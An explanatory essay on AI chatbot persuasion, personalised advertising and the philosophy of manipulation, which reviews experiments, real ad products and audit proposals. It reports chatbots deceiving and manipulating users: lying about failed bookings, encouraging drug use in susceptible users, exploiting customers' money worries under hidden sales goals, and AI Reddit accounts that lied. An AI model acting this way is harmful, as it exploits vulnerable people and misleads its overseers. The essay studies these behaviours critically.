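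The most successful warning so far was also the most specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flags manipulative messages during a conversation. It names the tactic, highlights the manipulative wording and explains what hidden aim it may serve. In an experiment with 488 people and a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, beliefs shifted 78% less with the interface than without it. One person who tried an early version had sensed that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the flags identified the technique for them.

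The 78% figure should be treated with some caution because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show whether the same flags would turn people against honest advice. No group got a vague warning at the same points in the conversation, so the interruptions alone may explain part of the effect. Outside a laboratory, the interface would also have to work out the chatbot's hidden aim, which the company that built it would prefer not to disclose. The detection tools mentioned in the previous section were poor at identifying which conversations had changed people's minds.

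Together, these experiments suggest that the covert-steering view is right that the labels companies usually offer do little to help people resist, but too pessimistic about warnings in general. People who learn exactly what a chatbot is trying to do, and how, can resist much of its influence, but the seller has that information and little reason to share it.

### Escaping without noticing

Users might not have to notice the steering to counter it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that users can add to a question when a chatbot has instructions to favour a sponsored product, such as a flight that costs twice as much. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero across two OpenAI models.

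The title suggests why this might work. A table has the same columns for every option, which leaves less room for faint praise. But the test counted what the models recommended, and no real customers took part. A company could also tell its assistant to fill in the table selectively. And a table doesn't help with a single well-timed message, because there are no other options to compare.

### Noticing that an offer was made for you

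*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people notice tailoring. The study's chatbot built a profile of each user's interests, personality and demographics from the conversation, then worked adverts for suitable products into its answers. Of the people whose chatbot carried an advertising disclosure, 49% noticed no adverts. Many who noticed the products took them for ordinary suggestions. People who saw no disclosure found answers with adverts more credible and helpful than answers without them. Once they learned about the adverts, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

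These figures are rough because the study split only 179 participants into three groups. It also had no group that saw untargeted adverts, so it can't show whether people could tell a product chosen for them from one chosen at random. But if half of them didn't realise a product was an advert, it seems unlikely that many realised the software had picked it to suit their personality.

The film company could test this by sending each user an offer fitted either to her own records or to a randomly chosen stranger's, then asking whether it had used information about her to write the offer. If people said yes equally often in both groups, they couldn't tell when an offer was fitted to them. With about 1,400 people in each group, the company could reliably distinguish 30% saying yes from 35%. It should ask separately whether the message was trying to influence them, whose interest it served and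 what technique it used. To avoid mistaking general suspicion for detection, it should also put the same questions to people who got a plain announcement.

That would show what people miss, but not whether missing it makes them buy. The company can't control who notices, but it could test this by telling some users what it is doing. Half would get the Thursday offer alone, and half would get it with a note saying, "We are selling this. We chose tonight because you slept badly, and we quoted the daily price because your account is nearly empty." If the note cut sales from 9.7% to just under 5%, about 450 people in each group would be enough to detect the drop.

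A fall in sales could still mean only that people dislike being watched. So the company would also need to test an offer tailored to serve the user's own interests, with an equally frank note explaining that the company had waited until after payday so that she wouldn't go overdrawn. If both notes cut sales by the same proportion, people object to the tailoring itself, as the small-gains view suggests they often do. If sales fell only for the Thursday offer, its success had depended on her not knowing the reason for its timing.

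## Does it happen in real products?

Researchers paid most of the participants in the experiments described so far, and paid participants read what the chatbot writes, while a customer can close the app. A model that manipulates people in a test may also never have done so to a customer. It is easy to confuse what companies are known to do with what their models could do if told to, or with guesses about what happens unseen.

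### Looking for the effects

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026, where campaigns had the money and the motive to use it. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. If the adverts had won people over, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races.

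This comparison can't rule out much, because a polling error of four points would hide an effect of half a point. The adverts were also one-way messages, while the chatbots that beat professional persuaders in experiments did so in long conversations.

Some campaigns used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. If the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, the campaign would gain 1.7 votes per 1,000 people targeted, which might matter in a very close race but would not show up in any poll. The low reply rate is good evidence that attention is scarce, but almost no evidence of how persuasive the chatbot was once someone answered.

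The same goes for foreign propaganda. In its first report on influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

One test outside the laboratory had a very different result. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. According to Linch, the accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid raters judged written arguments, the same model beat only about 78% of human writers. The Reddit accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. The forum's users were unpaid, but they had asked for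 counter-arguments. The result fits the sceptics' claim that attention is the main obstacle, and suggests that AI can be very persuasive in ordinary life once it has someone's attention.

### Do the same limits apply to selling?

Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but not revolutionary. A shopping assistant avoids much of the cost of reaching people because customers come to it with a question.

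Competition also limits political persuasion, since both sides can use the same models and their efforts may partly cancel out. But there may be nobody to argue for a rival service in a conversation with the film company's own assistant.

The fading of persuasion over several months, described earlier, matters little to a shop if its customers act within minutes.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, measured how quickly people act on an assistant's suggestion. They work for Scrunch AI, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. Their data came from a panel who had agreed to share both their browsing and their conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The main analysis covered cases where an assistant named a specific product at one of 20 large online retailers and the person had not visited that retailer in the previous week.

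After 2.07% of these answers, people visited the named product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% on the same weekday in earlier weeks. Half of the first visits to the shop came within 19 minutes of the answer. The researchers also checked whether people were simply looking at popular products. On days when someone opened a product page at the shop, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time, and one from a similar answer given to somebody else 1.5% of the time.

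Shops could rarely tell that a visit followed an assistant's recommendation. About 89% of these visits carried no sign of the assistant, and more than half followed a web search, so the shop would record those as ordinary search visits.

This supports the main reply to the sceptics, that an assistant could steer many shoppers without leaving much public trace. Elections produce polls and results that anyone can study. But if an assistant biased its recommendations, the shop would record a search, the customer would probably remember choosing the product herself, and the company running the assistant would keep the instructions and conversations.

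But the claim that this is already happening is conjecture. Iannelli and Ai found no evidence that the assistants were steering anyone, and they measured visits rather than purchases. We would expect little public evidence whether covert steering were common or nonexistent.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising in chatbots, by contrast, is documented. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advert below an answer.

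The signals that select the advert depend partly on the user's settings. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* help page for users lists them:

| Signal | Personalised adverts off | Personalised adverts on |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Used | Used |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Adverts the user has hidden or clicked on | Not used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Not used | Used, unless the user turns this off separately |

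It is less clear whether OpenAI asks for consent before it personalises adverts. Its help page tells users how to turn personalisation off, but Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks people to opt in first. The difference matters because many people never change a default setting. The rules may also vary by country, as OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

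OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that adverts run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot change a response, and that the chatbot has no access to an advert unless the user shares it. If these claims are true, ChatGPT is very different from the bookshop chatbots described earlier, which steered users in large part through how they described the books. But outsiders can't easily check the claims, as with any chatbot whose instructions are private.

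The documented system chooses which advert to show and which conversation to show it in. The advertiser supplies the headline and description, and OpenAI does not describe rewriting them for individual users. A film company that advertised this way could reach someone who had just asked what to watch, but it would not quote the daily price only to people who are short of money.

Timing is more worrying. OpenAI tells advertisers that people often use ChatGPT when they are "working toward a decision", and presents these as good moments for an advert. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* guide describes an auction that considers relevance as well as bids. Advertisers can also set the system to aim for "conversions", such as purchases. A system that learns from purchases could detect that people buy more when they are tired or upset, even if nobody programmed it to look for this. It is not known whether OpenAI's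 system has learned anything like this.

OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, which should rule out some of the moments when people are most vulnerable. Its examples don't include money worries.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That suggests people don't mind them much, but it is weak evidence that the adverts aren't steering people. In the experiment with two investment funds, people given bad advice were almost as satisfied as those given good advice.

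### Meta and the banks

Meta went further in one respect when it announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics for this purpose, and it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. Elsewhere, people who used the assistant could not opt out. This too is documented evidence that Meta tailors which adverts people see, but it doesn't show that Meta fits the wording to their weaknesses.

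AFM spoke to a selection of Dutch banks, investment firms and crypto companies for its November 2025 report. It found that they mostly made small changes for broad groups of customers, although banks might be expected to tailor more than most companies because their data is unusually revealing. A bank might show a banner for an investment account only to customers with at least €30,000. An investment app might list different popular shares in different countries. Even companies that sent personalised messages usually picked them from a library of standard texts, and they generally did not yet tailor the timing.

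The companies gave several reasons. Many could not combine customer data held in different systems. They did not trust AI to write messages without a person checking them, and they were unsure when a tailored suggestion would legally count as financial advice. Some also thought they could still improve their apps a lot for everyone, as the small-gains view would predict.

AFM relied partly on companies' own accounts of their practices, which they had reasons to present favourably. Still, the findings suggest that a company with someone's bank records isn't necessarily exploiting that person already. Most of the companies intend to tailor more, however, and many are developing chatbots that could become financial assistants.

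AFM also cites a field experiment that supports the tailored-help view. Customers who received an alert when they risked going overdrawn paid less in overdraft fees. The film company's assistant could use the same bank data to send that warning instead of an offer.

### What a business could tell its chatbot to do

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether chatbots given a hidden sales goal by a business would exploit customers. They asked 15 models to recommend one of two options in everyday situations, then gave each model the goal of promoting the other one.

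In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to support it. To measure this, the researchers wrote matching messages in which the customer was either short of money or not, and either anxious or calm. Across the nine open-source models, an openly stated sales goal increased how often the models used the customer's situation as a selling point. That increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones.

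More advanced models were not consistently better or worse. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini did not target customers who were short of money. But the newest Gemini model in the test exploited money worries more than most, with a difference of 21.6 points. Developers can apparently prevent this behaviour but don't always do so.

These results show what the model can do, but they don't establish whether real products do it. The researchers wrote both the customers' messages and the instructions, and did not test whether real people would follow the advice. They also chose only goals that went against the model's own recommendation, whereas a shop may often want to sell something that suits the customer.

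The study also shows that it would be hard to hold a business responsible. When a model was instructed to hide its goal, software could still detect that a reply exploited the customer's situation. It was much harder to tell whether the business had given the model a goal or the model had pushed the option on its own. Two people who tried this on a sample of 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

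### Steering that nobody asked for

A company could also end up with a manipulative chatbot by accident. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to a large number of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down.
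3. Training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those that users had approved of.
4. The updated chatbot started a new round.

The original model had safety training and almost always behaved well, except in some cases where users asked for advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error.

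The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and to manipulate only them, while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

A simplified calculation shows why training can produce this. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets approval from 98% of users, while one that gives each group what it approves of gets it from 100%. By the formula given earlier, tailoring adds 2 percentage points, which the chatbot can gain only by manipulating the people who are easiest to harm.

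Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

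All the users were simulated, and the models were much smaller than today's best. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger is still realistic if even a few real users reward bad advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But the update flattered users in general, and the case does not show that it singled out vulnerable people.

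El and Zou (2025) later used similar training in *Moloch's Bargain*, teaching two small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. In their summary, they report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing.

The 6.3% gain means that customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the pitches were equally good. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches containing misrepresentation to 2.60%, or about three more in every 1,000. It also comes from a different training method; the one that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. With the other model, one method raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but barely improved sales. So the training often made pitches less honest, but the study doesn't show that the dishonesty increased sales.

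The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons of two product descriptions, people said 56.2% of the time that the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy. They didn't actually buy anything, and the descriptions were not tailored to individual customers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found that a minority of users can affect how a model behaves more generally. They trained models on conversations with simulated users. When only 10% of those users had biased views, the model became more likely, on honesty tests, to contradict what it otherwise gave as true. In the study by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the harm was mostly limited to the susceptible users. The two teams used different conversations and tests, so it is hard to predict which pattern a real product would follow.

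Together, these studies make accidental steering plausible, especially if a company trains its assistant on sales or approval. Nobody has publicly shown that a shopping assistant has learned to pick out vulnerable customers in this way.

### Experiments that outsiders could check

AFM points out that as companies tailor their apps more, supervisors have more content to check and can see less of it. An auditor with one account sees only the version meant for that account. Auditors need access to a platform's experiments on its own users to find out whether tailoring steers people.

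Iannelli and Ai suggest measuring how much influence an assistant's recommendation has by randomly changing which of several suitable products it names, then recording what people do next. To test tailoring, the platform would keep the product and price fixed and randomly decide whether its system could use a person's past chats to choose the timing and wording of an offer. Comparing people who turn personalisation off with those who leave it on would not work, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

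The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of people bought after an untailored offer and 1.05% bought after an offer tailored using their past chats. The platform would need about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Academic researchers could rarely afford an experiment of this size, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

The auditors should agree on the measures and analysis before the experiment starts, so the company can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. They would also need to see the assistant's instructions and what its training rewards. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the sales goals they give their chatbots, so auditors wouldn't have to infer them from conversations.

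The auditors should also check for regret, as in the trials proposed earlier, but an average could hide serious harm. Suppose tailoring raises the share of buyers who regret their purchase from 10% to 30%, but only among the most vulnerable 2%. The overall share would rise to just 10.4%. The auditors would therefore have to measure regret separately among people the system had classed as tired, upset or short of money, which they could do only if the company shared those classifications.

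## When fitting an offer to a person becomes manipulation

Experiments can show whether a message changed someone's choice and whether she noticed. Deciding whether the message manipulated her also requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. Most place it somewhere in the wide range between giving a person good reasons and forcing her. Four accounts are especially useful for judging offers fitted to a person. They mostly lead to the same conclusions about the worst cases, but differ on whether an honest label makes a badly timed offer acceptable and whether software can manipulate people when nobody meant it to.

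### Five cases

1. **The reminder.** A patient installs an app to help her take her blood-pressure tablets. The app learns that she nearly always takes them if it reminds her while she is making breakfast, so it reminds her then.
2. **The discount.** The film company tells users it has classed as loss averse that they will lose its $5 discount by waiting, and tells everyone else that they will save $5 by subscribing now. Both messages are true.
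3. **The loan.** A lending app infers from a user's typing and spending that she is upset. At 1 a.m. it offers her £300 on accurately stated terms, without mentioning why it chose that hour.
4. **The labelled loan.** The app sends the same offer at the same hour. A note says that this is an advert, and that the lender chose this moment because people accept more loans when they are upset.
5. **The optimiser.** Nobody at the lender has thought about distress. Managers told a bandit algorithm to maximise the number of accepted loans, and it found by trial and error that offers at 1 a.m. do well with people who type in a certain way.

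### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that the person isn't aware of the influence, and that it works "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". They think influence must be deliberately hidden to count as manipulation. It usually also exploits weaknesses in the person's decision-making, and targeting the person individually makes the manipulation worse, but neither is required.

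The loan fits this well, because the user sees the offer but not the reason it arrived at 1 a.m. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, a Facebook strategy memo about identifying when teenagers felt vulnerable and showing them adverts then. They call the practice clearly manipulative, though Facebook denied engaging in it. The discount probably counts too, because a loss-averse user can't easily discover that other people got a different message. The reminder doesn't count, because the patient knows what it is for and whom it serves, though she may not know how the app picks the minute.

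The usual objection is that people can manipulate others openly. Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another example, an expert in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

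Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the pressure still makes her own decision. If she could have resisted, she acted for a bad reason, and if she couldn't, someone coerced her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. This keeps the categories distinct, but it stretches the idea of coercion a long way, since a father's sulking is not much like a threat.

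Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If one user works out why the offer came at 1 a.m. and another doesn't, the lender has manipulated only the second, although it treated both the same. He worries that governments would then educate the public instead of restraining the lender. Susser and colleagues partly answer this, because they also condemn manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, whether or not they work on everyone.

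### Influence that bypasses reflection

Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Under this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree and doesn't have to be hidden. The labelled loan may therefore still count as manipulative, because the note may not help the user much if she is too upset to think clearly about it. A lender that wanted her to reflect could send the same offer at ten the next morning.

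The word "sufficiently" is a problem because how much reflection an influence ought to involve is a moral question, so the definition seems to assume part of the answer it should provide. Many innocent influences also involve very little reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing smartly for an interview and graphic warnings about texting while driving. The tablet reminder is similar. It works best if the patient acts without deliberating, because she already did that when she installed the app.

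In his 2025 book, Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea, but thinks an approximate one is good enough to identify the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate. That approach is reasonable for lawmakers but less helpful with the discount, where one short, true sentence gives the user a fact to consider and also plays on her dislike of losing things.

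### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. To manipulate someone is to try to move her levers away from those settings:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them only when they are relevant.
- Desires should match what the person herself thinks she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

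Someone can therefore manipulate by telling the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill fears that her employer will lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he brings up her job because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The danger to her job may be real, but it has nothing to do with which family they should visit.

In the discount case, $5 is worth the same however the company describes it. If the company chooses the word "lose" to make the money feel more important than it is, this is trickery. But this depends on what the company believes, because *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the account as concerning what the manipulator *thinks* the proper standards are. A salesman who believed that missing a discount was a serious loss would not be manipulating anyone by saying so.

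The lender did not cause the user's distress, and a loan is relevant if she is upset about rent due tomorrow. But Noggle counts temptation as manipulation even when it is open, as when Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. So the lender manipulates the user if it is counting on her to borrow against her better judgement, even if the offer is labelled.

Critics of this account point to nagging, charm and emotional blackmail, which seem manipulative but needn't trick anyone. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle describes his 2025 response, the "Mistake Account", which holds that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. But pressure may not always work this way. Someone who agrees to a small request after the tenth reminder,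 just to get some peace, may be making a sensible decision.

### Careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation by the attitude of the person doing it. Someone acts manipulatively if both of these are true:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, using some method.
2. He disregards whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

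Good reasons may exist, and the manipulator may even know about them. What matters is why he chose the method. Klenk discusses notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The test is whether the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate. If they would have, because notifications increase use of the app, the notifications are manipulative. (Klenk's article has "no" at this point where his definition needs "yes".)

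On this account, the loan is manipulative with or without the label, because the lender chose the hour for its effect on acceptances. The discount is manipulative too if the company chose its wording based on sales alone. Even the reminder could be manipulative, depending on why the designers chose breakfast time. It isn't if they chose it because the patient can then remember why the tablets matter, but if they would use any time or wording that got her to swallow the tablet, they are manipulating her for her own good. Klenk accepts this kind of result and applies it to parents and well-meaning designers of nudges.

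The account treats a great deal of ordinary advertising as manipulative, so critics may think it too broad. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, so we can call an advert manipulative and then ask separately whether it does anything objectionable. That is consistent, but it leaves most of the moral question unanswered, and people who call the loan offer manipulative usually mean it as a criticism.

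### When nobody planned it

The optimiser is the hardest case for accounts that depend on what somebody intended. Carroll and colleagues identify four marks that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person in a certain way increases the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
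- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

The optimiser has an incentive, since it is rewarded for accepted loans and upset people accept more of them. It also influences people covertly. Whether it does harm depends on what would have happened to the borrowers without the loan, which may be hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues add that, in general, deciding which changes in a person are harmful requires a value judgement that measurement can't replace.

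Intent is harder to judge. When the bandit algorithm first sent an offer at 1 a.m., it was exploring, so the hour was more or less accidental. By the ten-thousandth offer, it was choosing that hour because it estimated that the alternatives were worse. Carroll and colleagues want to distinguish such accidental behaviour from systematic patterns. On one definition they discuss, a system intends an action, roughly, if it takes that action, could have done something else, and rates no alternative higher. The later offers meet that standard. But the algorithm has no concept of distress, so it is hard to say that it intends to exploit distress.

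The lender could test this by banning all messages after 11 p.m. If the algorithm then started sending messages at other times when the same people were upset, the pattern would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

Susser and colleagues require deliberate hiding, so on their account the optimiser's offers aren't manipulation as long as nobody knows about the pattern. Noggle's account has the same gap because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centered for this reason. Sunstein's definition easily covers the optimiser because it describes the influence rather than the influencer's intentions. Klenk's probably does too, since he suspects that machines are careless by nature because most of them can't grasp what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. This is less convincing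 for today's language models, which can discuss reasons at length, but it still applies to the optimiser, which only compares acceptance rates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to account for manipulation by software. Some philosophers say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". Another approach is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation, even if they never intended it.

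That option fits the lender best. The lender told a system to maximise accepted loans and gave it data that reveal when people are upset. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, chatbots learned to single out susceptible users, which showed that this kind of result is foreseeable. Once an analyst sees that 1 a.m. offers do best among upset users and leaves the system running, the lender is knowingly doing what it does in the third case. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

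### Where the accounts disagree

These verdicts follow from the definitions. The philosophers did not discuss these exact cases.

| | Hidden influence | Bypassed reflection | Trickery | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | No, because she reflected when she installed the app | No | Only if the designers don't care whether it shows her a reason |
| Discount | Yes | To some extent | Yes, if the company wants $5 to feel like more than it is | Yes, if the company chose the wording by sales alone |
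| Loan | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lender expects her to borrow against her better judgement | Yes |
| Labelled loan | No | Probably, if she is too upset to weigh the note | Same as for the loan | Yes |
| Optimiser | Not until someone knows about the pattern | Yes | Not until someone knows about the pattern | Yes |

The labelled loan matters most in practice. If manipulation has to be hidden, the lender can avoid it by telling borrowers that it times its offers by distress. Smith and colleagues, who define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, would presumably agree. On the other accounts, the lender probably has to stop timing its offers this way. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can manipulate us without deceiving us.

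A frank note removes one of the wrongs because the user learns why the offer came, and the experiments described earlier suggest that such specific warnings can help people resist. But the lender would still be trying to profit from a moment when she finds it hard to decide well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect indicator of manipulation, and it could mislead in the case of the labelled loan.

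A single definition of manipulation may not be necessary. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature makes an influence look manipulative and whether that feature is a problem. The discount looks manipulative because the company secretly sorts people by a psychological trait, but only a few dollars are at stake. The loan involves distress and debt, which most people will find much more troubling whether or not they call it manipulation.

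Calling something manipulation also doesn't prove that it is wrong overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, since an interrogator might use it to find a hidden bomb. On a common view, manipulation usually counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Even then, it would be better to get the same result without manipulating anyone.

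### Someone has to choose the hour

Supporters of the tailored-help view also argue more generally that no way of presenting options is neutral. A doctor describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so supporters see nothing wrong with choosing the order deliberately.

People are always under some influence, but that doesn't excuse every influence that someone chooses to exert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused for doing this just because some bumping was inevitable.

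The defence also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The doctor has to say something about the operation, but the lender doesn't have to offer a loan, and its system can always delay the offer.

Choosing a default for everyone also differs from searching for one person's weak moment. When an employer enrols all its staff in a pension, the staff, their union and journalists can see and criticise the choice. The employer doesn't need to know when an employee is least able to object. Only the user sees the hour the lender chose for her, and she can't compare it with anyone else's. The timing is also likely to work best when she is least able to judge it.

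But treating everyone alike can also do harm. Mills describes a message meant to encourage saving that backfired for a minority, who took it as permission to spend more now. A system with more information about those people could have avoided sending it to them. The tablet reminder also depends on searching for the right moment for one person, and hardly anyone would object to it.

The important difference is probably what the system looks for. The reminder app looks for the moment when the patient is best able to do what she has already decided to do, while the lender looks for the moment when the user is least able to stick to what she has decided. Uplift can be the same in both cases, so a designer has to find out what the person wants another way, such as by asking her.

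### Three burdens

A system that keeps adjusting its messages can also wrong people in ways that can't be seen in any single message. Mills calls these wrongs the burdens of hypernudges, and they don't depend on any particular definition of manipulation.

The *burden of avoidance* is the effort of turning down a system that keeps trying. The lender's system might respond to a refusal by offering £200 the next night. The user could delete the app, but perhaps not if she needs it to repay an earlier loan. Even the reminder app can create this burden, for example if the patient and her doctor decide to stop the tablets but the app keeps looking for better ways to persuade her to take them.

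The *burden of understanding* is the difficulty of finding out how and why the system is steering you. Other researchers have suggested letting people set the weights that a social network uses to rank posts, such as 25% for how recent a post is and 50% for how many likes it has. Mills thinks this would be harder than it sounds, because a user who gives some weight to "similarity to posts I have read" still doesn't know how the network measures similarity. If the system uses 100 variables and lets her adjust five, she also doesn't know why it chose those five. In 2013 a Facebook engineer said the company's news feed used up to 100,000 variables.

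Some controls avoid this problem by limiting what the system does rather than explaining how it works. A user can block loan offers after 10 p.m. without understanding the algorithm. But the company has to be willing to offer that control, which may cost it more money than any other.

People bear the *burden of experimentation* while the system is learning. Mills cites a report that Google Maps sends some drivers on slower routes to collect data on roads for which it has little. He also mentions that TikTok sometimes tries to learn more about people by showing them videos they may not like, and that Facebook once altered its news feed to see whether this changed users' moods.

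The experiment does much more harm when it involves debt. Suppose 6% of upset users accept a loan at 1 a.m. and 4% accept at 10 a.m. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in an ordinary test, the lender would need about 1,860 upset users at each hour. Roughly 110 of them would have borrowed at 1 a.m. before the lender had good evidence that the timing worked.

The timing trial proposed earlier, in which one group gets a film offer when they are most likely to be swayed, would impose this burden too. The researchers could reduce it by enrolling people who had agreed to take part, keeping the price low and refunding anyone who asked.

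### Does it help if people are glad afterwards?

The lender might argue that its customers are happy. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people directly. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of the ways it has changed them. This would base the judgement on what people say they want rather than someone else's idea of what is good for them.

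However, a high average satisfaction rate can hide regret among the people whose choices the timing changed. Suppose that 12 out of every 100 users accept the loan at 1 a.m., and that nine of those 12 are glad about it three months later. The lender can truthfully report that 75% of its borrowers are satisfied. But suppose eight of the 12 would also have accepted at 10 a.m., and seven of those eight are glad. The late-night timing then added four borrowers, and two of them regret the loan. The lender can't find this out without a comparison group that got the offer in the morning.

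People may also approve because they don't know what happened. Investors in the fund experiment described earlier were almost as satisfied with bad advice as with good, so a lender would have to explain how it timed an offer before asking borrowers whether they approved, if it wanted a meaningful answer. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after a full explanation, but people forgive an unwanted book more easily than a debt.

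The problem is deeper if the system changes what people want. Mills quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system rewarded for clicks may do best by making people's preferences more predictable. If months of late-night offers get someone used to borrowing, her approval of the offers may be a result of the steering, and so can't justify the steering. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how to weigh a person's judgement before such a change against her judgement afterwards.

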